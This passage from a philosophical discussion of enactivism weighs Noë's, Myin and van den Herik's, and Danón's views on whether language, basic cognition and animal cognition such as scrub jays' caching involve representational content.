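Noë thinks that Hutto and Myin concede too much to their opponents by accepting that language involves representations. He compares language to dancing, as something people do with their bodies and a way of exploring and finding things out. He says that enactivism, as he understands it, is remote from the idea that language is at its core a system for representing contents that can be true or false.

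The two sides are closer than this suggests. Noë also says that speakers constantly reflect on and criticise what they say, and Myin and van den Herik quote him in support of their view that understanding a word includes being able to explain it and to correct other people's use of it. Myin and van den Herik also don't think of contents as things that words or brains carry. In their example, someone asks a designer what the Eames lounge chair looks like. If she sketches a chair by Rietveld instead, she has made a mistake. But if she absent-mindedly doodles a chair, they say her drawing activity has no content. On their view, the content belongs to the activity and its context, which includes the question she was asked.

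Noë could accept most of this. The doodle is a harder case, because it still seems to be a picture of a chair rather than a lamp, even though nobody asked for one. A defender of modest content could say, as Raleigh did of the drawing of a house, that what a sketch shows doesn't depend on how anyone uses it.

Noë also objects to treating a human mind as an animal mind with language added. On his view, a person who looks at a book sees something to read, because books have a place in human life. She doesn't have the same experience as a monkey and then add a concept to it, because culture has thoroughly changed how she perceives. If Noë is right, it is hard to say which parts of an adult's mind are basic.

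### One mind or two

The philosopher Martin Weichold raises a related difficulty with the example of a woman walking to a theatre. Her walking seems to be basic cognition, an interaction between her body and the pavement. But she is walking there because she intends to go to the theatre, and that intention has content. If she has both a basic mind and a contentful mind, something has to connect them. Sachs reports a similar objection to his own view from the philosopher Mark Lance, who compared the view to chessboxing, a sport in which opponents alternate between chess and boxing. But when we see that the milk is on the table, we don't seem to switch between two activities.

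Myin and van den Herik reply that there is only one mind. Basic and content-involving cognition are both things that a whole person does, and "the two storeys belong to the story, not to the mind". When a girl writes "5" after "3 + 2", writing the 5 is giving the answer, not a contentless hand movement steered by an arithmetical thought. She could make marks before she could add, and over years of lessons she developed that ability into the ability to answer sums. The woman's walk is likewise intentional because of how it fits with other things she has done, such as buying a ticket or asking a friend to come.

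This removes the need for a connection between two components, but it explains less well what happens when habit leads someone to do something other than what they intended. Suppose the woman sets off for the theatre and absent-mindedly turns towards her office, as she does every weekday. She bought the ticket and told her friend, so her history still fits a walk to the theatre. A natural explanation of why that history stopped guiding her at the corner is that a habit took over from her intention. Myin and van den Herik could accept this description if "intention" and "habit" are names for two abilities of one person. They would still need to explain how the two abilities affect each other.

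Their paper also answers Steiner's worry that nearly all human skills would count as content-involving. They hold that talk can shape a skill without giving it content. Someone had to write the script of *Saturday Night Fever*, and the film may help explain how people dance to disco music, but their dancing doesn't describe anything. For the same reason, Hutto and Myin can agree with Noë that culture changes how we perceive without agreeing that it gives content to everything it changes.

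### Animals that learn about absent food

Laura Danón argues that Hutto and Satne's two kinds of intentionality leave out many animals. If an animal's response to an object doesn't depend on how the animal takes the object to be, the response should stay much the same each time, unless something such as an injury or a predator interferes. But woodpecker finches, which use twigs to get larvae out of holes, shorten a twig that is too long and break off its side shoots. One could say that the finch is set to respond to some combinations of features by poking and to others by trimming. Danón finds this rather arbitrary, and she has a stronger example.

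Nicola Clayton and colleagues let scrub jays hide crickets on one side of a tray of sand and peanuts on the other. The birds got the tray back after either one day, when the crickets were still fresh, or four days, when they had rotted. Jays prefer fresh crickets to peanuts, and on the first two trials most looked for crickets first even after four days. By the third trial, all the jays went to the peanuts first after four days, while most still went to the crickets first after one day. The food was buried, so the jays couldn't see its condition. Danón concludes that they remembered what they had hidden, where, and how long ago, and that they took the crickets to be fresh or rotten. The jays had also been wrong about how long crickets last, and had learned from it.

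Myin and van den Herik say that content explains a creature's behavior only once the creature is sensitive to that content. Danón can claim that the jays meet this condition, because they correct their expectations. Myin and van den Herik would probably answer that the jays are sensitive to bad meals, not to falsehood, since being true or false goes beyond succeeding or failing in the task at hand. But what the jays had learned about crickets affected where they searched only in combination with what they had hidden there and how long ago, so they hadn't simply learned to avoid crickets or one side of the tray. Similarly, one of Sally's beliefs leads to different conclusions depending on what else she believes. Hutto and Myin could still call this correspondence without content, as Myin did with the songbird.

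Danón proposes a third kind of intentionality, between ur-intentionality and the kind that depends on language. On this view, some animals and infants would represent particular things as having particular properties, but not in representations structured like sentences. The kind of content that only people have would still require social practices. The proposal keeps much of Hutto and Satne's account of how claims began, but drops the idea that all content began with claims.

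Danón's proposal would also make Tom's learning easier to explain. If he can already see the cat as being beside the mat, Ava's correction gives him something to compare with what he said, and he mainly has to learn that words can fit or fail to fit what he sees. On Hutto and Myin's narrower notion of content, he comes to language with directedness, habits and a sensitivity to approval, and the practice of making claims has to make it possible for him to be right or wrong about the cat at all. The more kinds of accuracy they deny to animals and infants, the more this practice has to provide. They also have to explain how learning to make claims gives accuracy conditions to a picture of a kitchen that Ava never mentions to anyone.
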